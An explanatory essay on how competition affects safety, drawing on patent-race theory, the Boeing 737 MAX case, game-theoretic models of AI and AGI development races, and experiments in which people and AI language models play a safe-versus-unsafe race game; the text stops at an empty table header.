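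A lead can therefore make the leader less dangerous and the laggard more dangerous, until the laggard gives up. Hörner's result is another reason to doubt that a large lead brings safety, because a developer well ahead of its rivals may still be spending heavily to put itself out of reach. The closer it is to doing so, the more it gains from a shortcut.

The calculation also assumes that the laggard loses nothing more by giving up. A firm can close a research program and put its money elsewhere, but a government that fears its rival can't leave an arms race so easily. The Soviet Union was four years behind with the atomic bomb and did not quit. If being far behind were worth −50 in the example instead of 0, the laggard would readily spend 4 for an even chance of a better position, and a two-step lead would not decide the race.

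## Airliners: repeated competition in which a crash costs future sales

Boeing and Airbus have competed to sell airliners for decades, and neither has driven the other out. Together they hold 88 percent of the market, according to the University of St. Thomas' *Economics of a Tragedy*. An airline that buys from one company this year may buy from the other next time, so no single order settles the race. Each company also has to sell its next aircraft to customers who remember the last one, which gives it a reason to be careful. A company competing for a single prize doesn't have that reason.

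### When future sales keep a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this reason is strong enough. They leave out courts and inspectors and assume that managers care only about money. Buyers can't judge quality before they buy. If a firm cheats, however, all buyers find out by the next period and never trust it again. So a firm can cheat once, by selling a cheap product at the price of a good one, or it can keep selling good products. It stays honest if

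(one-time profit from cheating) / (yearly profit from honesty) < (1 + r) / r

where r is the interest rate. At 5 percent the right-hand side is 21, so a firm that earns 10 a year turns down any one-time profit below 210. At 20 percent it is 6, and the firm cheats for anything above 60. A firm that badly needs cash now behaves as if the rate were high.

If competition pushes the price down to cost, an honest firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by cheating on quality. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay a premium to get good quality and will distrust a firm that charges less. Price competition can therefore weaken a firm's reason to take care.

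Reputation also stops working, by backward induction, if everyone knows when the firm will close, but it can still work if nobody knows the date.

Aircraft differ from Klein and Leffler's products because a shortcut may never cause a crash. With that added, care pays if

added chance of a crash × share of future profit lost × value of future profit > saving from the shortcut

Suppose a manufacturer's future profits are worth 200 today, and skipping a design check saves 15 but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a crash. If a crash ended all its sales, the expected loss would be 20, so the manufacturer would do the check. If a crash ended only half its sales, the expected loss would be 10, and skipping the check would be profitable. Skipping it would also be profitable if the crash ended all sales but happened ten years later, because at 5 percent interest the expected loss would be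 worth only 12.3 today.

### What a crash costs the manufacturer

Economists mostly measure the loss with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an accident with the price predicted from the rest of the market. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that fatal crashes that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure cost its manufacturer's shareholders $21.3 million on average. Lawsuits and regulation did not seem to explain the whole loss, which suggests that investors also expected lost sales. But the loss is tiny compared with the billions of dollars it costs to develop an airliner.

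Investors seem to care who was at fault. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a manufacturer's shares typically fall by nearly half a percent after an accident. The initial fall is significant only when the manufacturer may be to blame, and in those cases the shares keep drifting down for weeks, while in other cases they recover.

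Rivals can gain from a manufacturer's safety problems. In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied eight nonfatal incidents with Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell around the dates of the incidents, while those of Airbus and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer rose.

Blame is less precise further down the supply chain. In *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021) found that engine makers' share prices fall by an average of 1.64 percent in one day after an air disaster, whether or not their engines were involved. Because this loss falls on careful and careless firms alike, it gives them little reason to improve safety.

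Passengers forget crashes quickly. Barnett and Lofaso (1983) could find no sign that travelers were choosing other aircraft less than a year after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979. The economist Savage notes that safety is arguably the most important quality in aviation, yet firms rarely compete over it openly. Being careful therefore wins a manufacturer few customers and mostly keeps it from losing them.

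Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that share prices motivate anyone to improve safety. They accept that airline shares move a lot after accidents, but attribute this to short-term investors. Their evidence concerns airlines, not manufacturers, but event studies of manufacturers have a similar gap, because they measure what investors expect to lose and don't show that anyone designed a safer aircraft as a result.

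### Regulators and investigators

Flying has nevertheless become extremely safe. According to Akyildirim and colleagues, about one passenger in 82 million died in 2017, the safest year on record at the time.

Governments also set safety standards, so reputation can't be the only reason flying is safe. The United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes around 1978, and airlines then competed harder on price, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on regulating safety. Fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before the change and 3.8 a year after it, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The figures suggest that fierce competition need not make flying more dangerous when a regulator sets a minimum standard. They don't show that competition made it safer, because accidents might have fallen anyway as aircraft improved.

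Accident investigation gives firms and buyers information that neither competition nor a minimum standard provides. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the inquiry, the manufacturer's country takes part, and the purpose is to prevent another crash. Investigators publish what they find, so Airbus can learn from a Boeing crash. They also find out which firm failed its buyers, which Klein and Leffler assume buyers can do themselves without effort or expense. Rose's *Fear of Flying* (1992) suggests that the intense interest of the public, the media and academics may be the ultimate reason that safety keeps improving.

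But publishing a lesson doesn't ensure that anyone applies it. In January 2013, regulators grounded Boeing's new 787 worldwide after two battery fires. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2014 that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA had supervised it poorly. Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Congressional investigators later found many of the same failings in that program.

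### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency from new engines. Its main competitor was Boeing's 737, which dated from the 1960s. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade instead of putting new engines on the 737.

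That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing changed its plan. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus but also promised to buy 100 of the re-engined 737s, and in August Boeing launched the new model, the 737 MAX. One industry analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for developing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes these events and what followed.

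The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

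Several people at Boeing had seen signs of danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated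 the two steps.

The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees authorized to check the design on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure". Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

### Two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS more than 20 times after takeoff from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, the same fault had occurred on the same aircraft, but a third pilot in the cockpit showed the crew how to cut power to the system. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

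Boeing and the FAA sent pilots warnings that did not mention MCAS by name. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the model before the FAA did on March 13.

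The first of five themes in the committee's findings was production pressure. Boeing faced "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, and in several cases its efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule endangered passengers. The other themes were faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency.

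The committee doesn't attribute the crashes to competition alone. Some former employees said that Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas led it to put financial goals ahead of engineering ones. Schedule pressure was also not unique to the MAX. But the American Airlines order set off the decision to re-engine the 737, and Boeing hurried even though it stood to lose part of one customer's business, not the whole market, so competition without a final prize can still create urgent deadlines.

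### Why the threat of lost sales was not enough

Boeing had a lot to lose from a crash. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX, which comes to at least $43 billion on the more than 3,600 ordered by the time the FAA approved the aircraft. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, more than twice what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft.

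Some of the savings were tiny compared with the losses at stake. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics. Even at $500 an hour, that saved only $1 million. The cut made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by less than about one in 19,000. It's unclear whether the extra testing would have caught the fault in MCAS, but a firm that weighed the risk this way would probably not have made the cut.

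Boeing's managers probably didn't weigh it this way, because they assumed pilots would handle a malfunction. The committee found that the program's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Fear of losing customers can't deter a firm from a risk it doesn't recognize. The managers' own incentives may have mattered too. Boeing rewarded the chief engineer with company stock for keeping to schedule, and both he and the program's general manager had moved to other jobs before the first crash.

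The prospect of losing future sales can make a manufacturer careful only if buyers can see the harm and trace it to the right firm, and if the market survives so that they can buy elsewhere. The MAX was in service for 17 months before its first fatal crash. Fifteen crashes over the life of a fleet is a terrible record, but they are spread over so many flights that an airline could operate the aircraft for years without noticing anything wrong.

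After the first crash, it was hard to tell who was at fault, because Lion Air had a poor safety record and a Florida company had rebuilt the faulty sensor. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 the following March, days before the second. Share prices have many causes, but the rise fits Krieger and Chen's finding that investors punish a manufacturer when they think it may be at fault. The second crash happened in similar circumstances, which made it much harder to overlook the aircraft's design as a possible cause.

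The punishment did not solve Boeing's problems, even once the cause was clear. After the incidents of 2024, the FAA audited 737 MAX production and found 33 failures in 89 tests, according to Cró and colleagues. Airlines can't easily leave a manufacturer when there is only one other large one, and those with many Boeing aircraft are also hurt when the planes are grounded. Southwest Airlines had 34 of the grounded aircraft and reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each.

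But Boeing's customers could move some of their business to Airbus because the airlines, Airbus and almost all passengers were still there after the crashes. A disaster that ended the whole market would leave no customers to punish the firm that caused it.

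## Short races, long races and the racer who is behind

Many races offer both a steady income along the way, as Boeing and Airbus have, and a large prize at the end, which is the only reward in Armstrong's race model. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model such a race between companies developing AI. They find that the race's length strongly affects how careful the companies are, because a distant prize adds little to a company's average earnings per round.

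### Two companies and many rounds

In each round, each company works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 and moves a company one step forward. Unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, moves it 1.5 steps. The two companies also share a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speed. If both work safely, each earns 2 − 1 = 1, and if both work unsafely, each earns 2. If only one works unsafely, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. The first company to finish the last step wins a prize of 10,000, and companies that finish together split it.

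A company that always works unsafely has some chance of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that chance. At least in the basic version of the model, the harm falls only on the company itself.

A company can follow one of three strategies. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy whatever its rival did in the previous round.

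The companies don't calculate which strategy is best. They imitate each other. The model has a population of 100 companies that race in pairs, and from time to time one of them compares its average earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings))

where β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. If β is 0.1 and the other company earns 10 more, the chance of copying it is 73 percent. Now and then a company also tries a strategy that nobody else is using. Usually the experiment dies out, but sometimes everyone adopts it. In the long run, the population spends most of its time on whichever strategy spreads most easily. When two strategies compete in a large population, that is the one that earns more when half the companies use each.

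### When the prize is close

Suppose the race takes 100 safe rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market. The table gives average earnings per round when the setback risk is 60 percent. The last column is for a race of a million rounds with the same prize.

| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 51 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 61 | 0.97 |
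| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 31 | 0.80 |

In the short race, companies do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But if half are safe, the safe ones average about 26 and the unsafe ones about 46, so unsafe work spreads.

Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for the short race. Two unsafe companies finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the setback risk. Safety is better for the companies as a group if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

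p > 1 − 1/s

Safety spreads by imitation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from a population split evenly between safe and unsafe companies. A safe company wins half a prize against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one, so it averages a quarter of a prize. An unsafe company wins a whole prize against a safe company and half a prize against another unsafe one, so it averages three quarters of a prize, or three times as much.

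With unsafe work 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and is best for the group, and above 0.78 the same is true of safe work. Between the two thresholds, unsafe work takes over even though the companies would all be better off working safely, and the paper recommends regulation in this range. From 0.67 to 0.78, a company surrounded by safe rivals would lose by turning unsafe, so a safe population has a reason to stay safe. But when companies occasionally try the other approach, the population still shifts from safe to unsafe work more easily than it shifts back.

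Copying an unsafe rival doesn't help in a short race. The rival gains half a step in the first round, and a company that only matches it from then on never closes the gap.

With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. The lower threshold stays the same. Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) put the companies on a network where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe work became much rarer at almost every level of risk. When every company had the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed.

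### When the prize is far away

In the race of a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so the companies earn most of their income from the market. At a setback risk of 60 percent, an unsafe company facing a safe one earns slightly less than each of two safe companies facing each other, because, like an airliner maker, it has a steady income to lose.

The copying strategy now works too. A half-step difference no longer matters, and from the second round on the unsafe company has no larger market share than its rival, so it gains nothing from the risk it has taken.

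Safety can spread even when all the companies would earn more by being unsafe. If nobody monitors them, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones whenever the setback risk is below 50 percent, but companies that start safe and copy their rivals prevail over unsafe ones whenever it is above 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the companies settle on being safe and earn 1 a round, though they could all earn 1.2 by being unsafe. If monitoring gives an unsafe company a 50 percent chance of exposure in each round, and it loses that round's income when exposed, safety spreads at every level of setback risk, though companies would earn more by being unsafe when the risk is below 33 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policy should encourage risk-taking, for example through lighter monitoring.

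There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The first is that it is based only on the companies' earnings. In an extension, a setback also takes some or all of the rival's earnings, but customers and bystanders are still assumed to lose nothing. So a risk worth taking for the two companies may be bad for everyone else.

The second is that the formulas assign no setback risk to a company that copies an unsafe rival, even though it works unsafely in almost every round. If it carried the same risk as its rival, the copying strategy would prevail only at risks above 50 percent, which is the range where safety is beneficial. The excess caution would then disappear in the case without monitoring, but not in the case with it.

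The contrast between short and long races doesn't depend on this detail. With the same technology and the same 60 percent risk, companies work unsafely if the prize is near and safely if it is far off. The paper adds that claims about how close a breakthrough is might change the race, an effect the model leaves out. If companies act on their beliefs about how close it is, such claims could make them less careful even if the claims are wrong.

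### A laggard that can wait

This model leaves out safety improvements over time and strategies that depend on who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, includes both in a model of two states competing for a lasting military or political advantage.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More capable versions improve a state's chance of victory but raise the risk of a disaster, which hurts both states. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster −1. Enmity is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

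A simplified case gives the laggard's reasoning. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. Deploying its best version now has some chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster, and in both cases the laggard avoids the loss of e. It therefore gambles if

e × chance of ending the race > chance of disaster

Suppose the laggard's version would win 9 percent of the time and cause a disaster 11 percent of the time, so it ends the race 20 percent of the time. At enmity 0.9 the left side is 0.18, which is above the 0.11 chance of disaster, so the laggard gambles even though it is more likely to cause a disaster than to win. At enmity 0.5 the left side is 0.10, and the laggard waits. If its version would win only 1 percent of the time, with the same chance of disaster, the laggard waits even at enmity 0.9, because the left side is 0.108. Waiting is more attractive in the full model, because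 the laggard may catch up.

A state that is behind holds back if it doesn't mind losing much or has almost no chance of winning. It is most dangerous when it is desperate and fairly capable. Holding back also differs from quitting a patent race. Research costs nothing in this model, so a state that waits keeps learning and may still catch up.

When the laggard catches up, the effect on safety depends on enmity. In one of the paper's examples, a state that deploys the best version it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge has a 1 percent chance. If enmity is high, a laggard at the first level is desperate enough to deploy its best version. Once it reaches the second level, it gets the same performance at the lower risk, so catching up makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate, the laggard waits at the first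 level but is willing to deploy once it catches up, so the race becomes more dangerous. If enmity is very low, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

In Armstrong's model with full knowledge, evenly matched teams are the most reckless, because they have only one chance and even a slight advantage decides the race. In the model discussed here, an evenly matched state that holds back still has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version. A desperate state that is behind can also make the leader reckless, because the leader can win first and so prevent it from causing a disaster.

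Stafford and two coauthors also get the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it and when more than two states compete. The pattern broadly holds when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

### When a safety improvement makes a race more dangerous

States that can choose how much risk to take may use a technology more recklessly when it becomes safer, an effect called risk compensation. The paper illustrates this with a leader one level ahead of its rival, enmity of 0.3, and a 5 percent chance of disaster from deploying a weaker version. The total risks below follow from the model's formulas.

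| Chance of disaster from deploying the best version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22 percent | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4 percent |
| 18 percent | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their best version if the laggard catches up | 9 percent |
| 16 percent | Both use their best version from the start | 17 percent |
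| 5 percent | Both use their best version from the start | 5 percent |

Cutting the danger of the best version from 22 to 16 percent more than quadruples the total risk. Every further improvement lowers the risk, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. But in this example, even cutting the danger to 5 percent leaves the race slightly more dangerous than it was at the start.

These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. In the middle range of danger, each state may hold back only if it expects the other to. At a danger of 22 percent, two suspicious states would use their best version once they were level, and the leader would use the weaker version before then. The total risk would be about 10 percent instead of 4. Cutting the danger to 16 percent would still raise the total risk to 17 percent, but cutting it to 5 percent would halve that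 risk.

A safety improvement is more likely to help when enmity is higher, because hostile states deploy their best version even when it is very dangerous. Friendlier rivals show more restraint, which a safety improvement can weaken. Lower enmity itself never increases the total risk in the model.

The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until they can reduce the danger a great deal, or work on making the weaker version of the weapon safer so that states prefer it. It also warns against reading this as a case against safety research in general. The advice would be hard to follow, because researchers would need to know how close rival governments are to deploying a weapon, which governments don't usually disclose.

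### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han, who was first author on the 2019 model, tested a version of the company race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 340 finished. Each played one race against a stranger, with the same earnings per round as in the model and a prize of 100 units, worth £2. The races averaged between nine and ten rounds.

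Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, and the risk was proportionally lower for players who chose it less often.

In theory, two safe players in this game earn 59 on average and two unsafe players earn 68 before accounting for the risk of a setback, so the safe pair does better once the maximum risk exceeds 13 percent. At its standard settings, the researchers' imitation model predicts that players choose unsafe development 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent.

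The participants chose it 64 percent of the time when the risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when the risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that people would act more safely at a 90 percent risk than at a 60 percent risk, but they found no difference. The effect size (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals) was 0.03. They added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results. It differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32, which are fairly small effects and only just statistically significant. The results also didn't support a second registered hypothesis, that people who chose riskier gambles beforehand would act less safely in the race.

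The paper's main findings come from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The effect in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After rounds in which both players had been unsafe, the estimated odds of being unsafe again were slightly higher for players who were ahead. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

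Unsafe choices put people ahead, so people inclined to take risks will often be leading. This can hide a real tendency to gamble among those who are behind. Winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment that gave some players a random head start could separate the two effects, but in this one everyone started level.

The results are mixed for the 2019 model. People do copy their rivals, as one of its strategies assumes. But they responded much less to the setback risk than imitation predicts, and the researchers could match the data only by making imitation very weak and experimentation frequent. At the fitted value of β, a company that saw a rival earning 50 more would copy it only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The experiment also did not vary the length of the race, the model's most important factor.

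The experiment gives the model of Stafford and colleagues less support than the paper's title suggests. Players couldn't wait for a safer technology, and no treatment varied how much they minded losing. Because only a winner could suffer a setback, players who were behind also risked nothing by being unsafe unless they caught up. This rule could even make losing better than tying. Against a rival that is always unsafe, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player that starts safe and then copies its rival stays half a step behind and earns about 17 on average. A player that is unsafe from the start ties and earns about 7.

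### What AI models did

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which Han also co-authored, repeats the race with seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played both companies in ten races at each level of risk. The paper gives detailed figures by risk level for five of the models.

| Share of choices that were unsafe, by maximum setback risk | 10 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
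|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the imitation model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but far less sharply than the theory predicts. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It was unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, so it was probably safe at 60 percent risk too. This pattern earns two players the most, but the 2019 model predicts that companies in a short race will fail to reach it.

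The models also reacted differently to the state of the race. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5 nano, whose choices depended mainly on the gap between the players.

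GPT-5 nano also gives the clearest sign that a racer takes more risks when it is behind. In races with three to five players, it chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4 nano did so 84 and 87 percent of the time, a negligible difference. GPT-5 nano's pattern reversed when the researchers told it to play a company executive willing to take large risks, perhaps because the copies that took more risks had already moved into the lead.

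Unsafe choices did not steadily increase with more competitors, contrary to the 2019 model's prediction. GPT-5 nano's rate of unsafe choices was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. This is weak evidence either way, because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and group size, and earnings per round also changed with the number of players.

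It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent. Its choices also changed when the researchers showed it the correct arithmetic. If a model can't keep track of who is ahead, falling behind can't be the reason it gambles, even if its choices fit that pattern.

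Instructions had a larger effect than the race itself. For five of the seven models, the researchers varied the executive's appetite for risk in six steps. Moving from the lowest to the highest appetite raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among the models in the table, raising the setback risk from 10 to 90 percent changed that share by at most 46 points.

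## Three AI laboratories competing for one prize

The companies in Han's model choose in each round whether to work safely or unsafely. For an AI laboratory, this is mostly a choice about budgets, because the researchers and computer chips used to make a model more capable could be used to make it safer instead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster but slows the firm down.

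### Why more firms go faster

When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed. Suppose, for example, that equal firms win in proportion to their speed, and that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. If one firm takes less care and goes 10 percent faster, its chance of winning against one rival rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, so it wins about 5 percent more often. Against four rivals, its chance rises from 20 to 21.6 percent, so it wins about 8 percent more often. The extra danger in each win is the same in both cases, so the firm has more reason to cut safety when it has more rivals.

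Past a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Suppose winning safely is worth 100, losing a safe race is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −200 to every firm. Once the chance of disaster exceeds one in three, a firm would rather nobody built AGI than win the race itself. At 40 percent, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, but a rival's win is worth −80. Dropping out doesn't stop the others, so the firm keeps racing.

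Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. It could be why some heads of AI companies warn about AGI while investing billions in it, and why a firm might sincerely want a rule that binds the whole industry.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region", and proposes liability as a way out. All the firms would suffer in a disaster, but only the firm that deployed the system would pay damages, so liability gives it a reason to hold back. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but the paper argues that liability would still help because the same failures of control would cause both extinction and smaller disasters.

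More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources can make the race safer, presumably because a firm that expects AGI to be worth having spends some of the extra resources on protecting it. Above that number, they make the race more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. Limiting only chips could make the race more dangerous when there are few firms.

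### When two rivals are the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In this model every player releases its own version of a technology, and the least restrained version determines the danger to everyone, whoever wins. A player stricter than its rivals gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally careless, to a degree determined by the player who most wants to win.

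In the invented example, going 10 percent faster adds 2.4 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning against one rival but only 1.6 points against four. If the added danger matters to the firm only when it wins, the expected harm falls even faster than this gain as rivals join, so firms become more reckless. If the danger matters in full whoever wins, as Polborn assumes, more rivals make firms less reckless, and a two-firm race is the worst case. By Polborn's formula, this holds only when winning is worth no more to the firms than avoiding a disaster. If winning is worth more, adding a third firm makes matters worse.

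So it matters where the danger comes from. AI laboratories train and use powerful models before anyone has won, which fits Polborn's assumption better. But each additional laboratory may make its own mistakes, and a model in which only the most careless player matters omits those mistakes.

### Hazard and a prize for arriving early

Gan models a race between three laboratories numerically. The race starts when an AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

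Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up research. By the end of the race, the same computing power produces ten times as much progress as at the start. But quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, so the laboratories have to cut it drastically to slow down. If they reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 25 percent, the race lasts 22 months instead of 18.

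The hazard at any moment is

(danger of the current model + danger of each advance × pace of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety knowledge grows over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard by about 64 percent. If the hazard over the whole race adds up to H, the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), so a total hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of disaster.

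Delay therefore makes the laboratories spend more months with dangerous models, but they reach each new level better prepared. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. In the main example, V is 8.3 percent a month when the laboratories put half their computing power into research. V falls as they slow down, because less danger is left to remove.

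A disaster at one laboratory ruins all three. Otherwise, each keeps a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. The chance of winning follows the logistic curve of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with arrival dates in place of scores. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how decisive an early arrival is. With Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a laboratory a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

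### When a laboratory stops accepting delay

Suppose the three laboratories are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its chance of winning would fall by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is a loss of 0.05 on a prize of 3. The laboratory can expect 2 in total, from its business worth 1 and a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it would lose 2.5 percent. It would lose another 0.25 percent by collecting everything a month later, for a total of 2.75 percent.

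In return the total hazard falls, but only by a third of V, because the laboratory's own work causes only a third of the hazard. It accepts the month if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent. For N laboratories, a discount rate r, and a prize that makes up a share π of everything the industry stands to gain, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three laboratories (N = 3), r = 0.25 percent a month and π = 1/2, Nr is 0.75 percent and competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points. Racing laboratories therefore reject any delay that saves less than about 8.3 percent a month.

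If a rule sets the same pace for every laboratory, none loses its place by delaying, and the industry counts all of the hazard that a delay removes. It accepts any month of delay with a safety benefit of at least r, or 0.25 percent. Racing laboratories require a benefit 33 times as large.

| | Computing power in research | Length of the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
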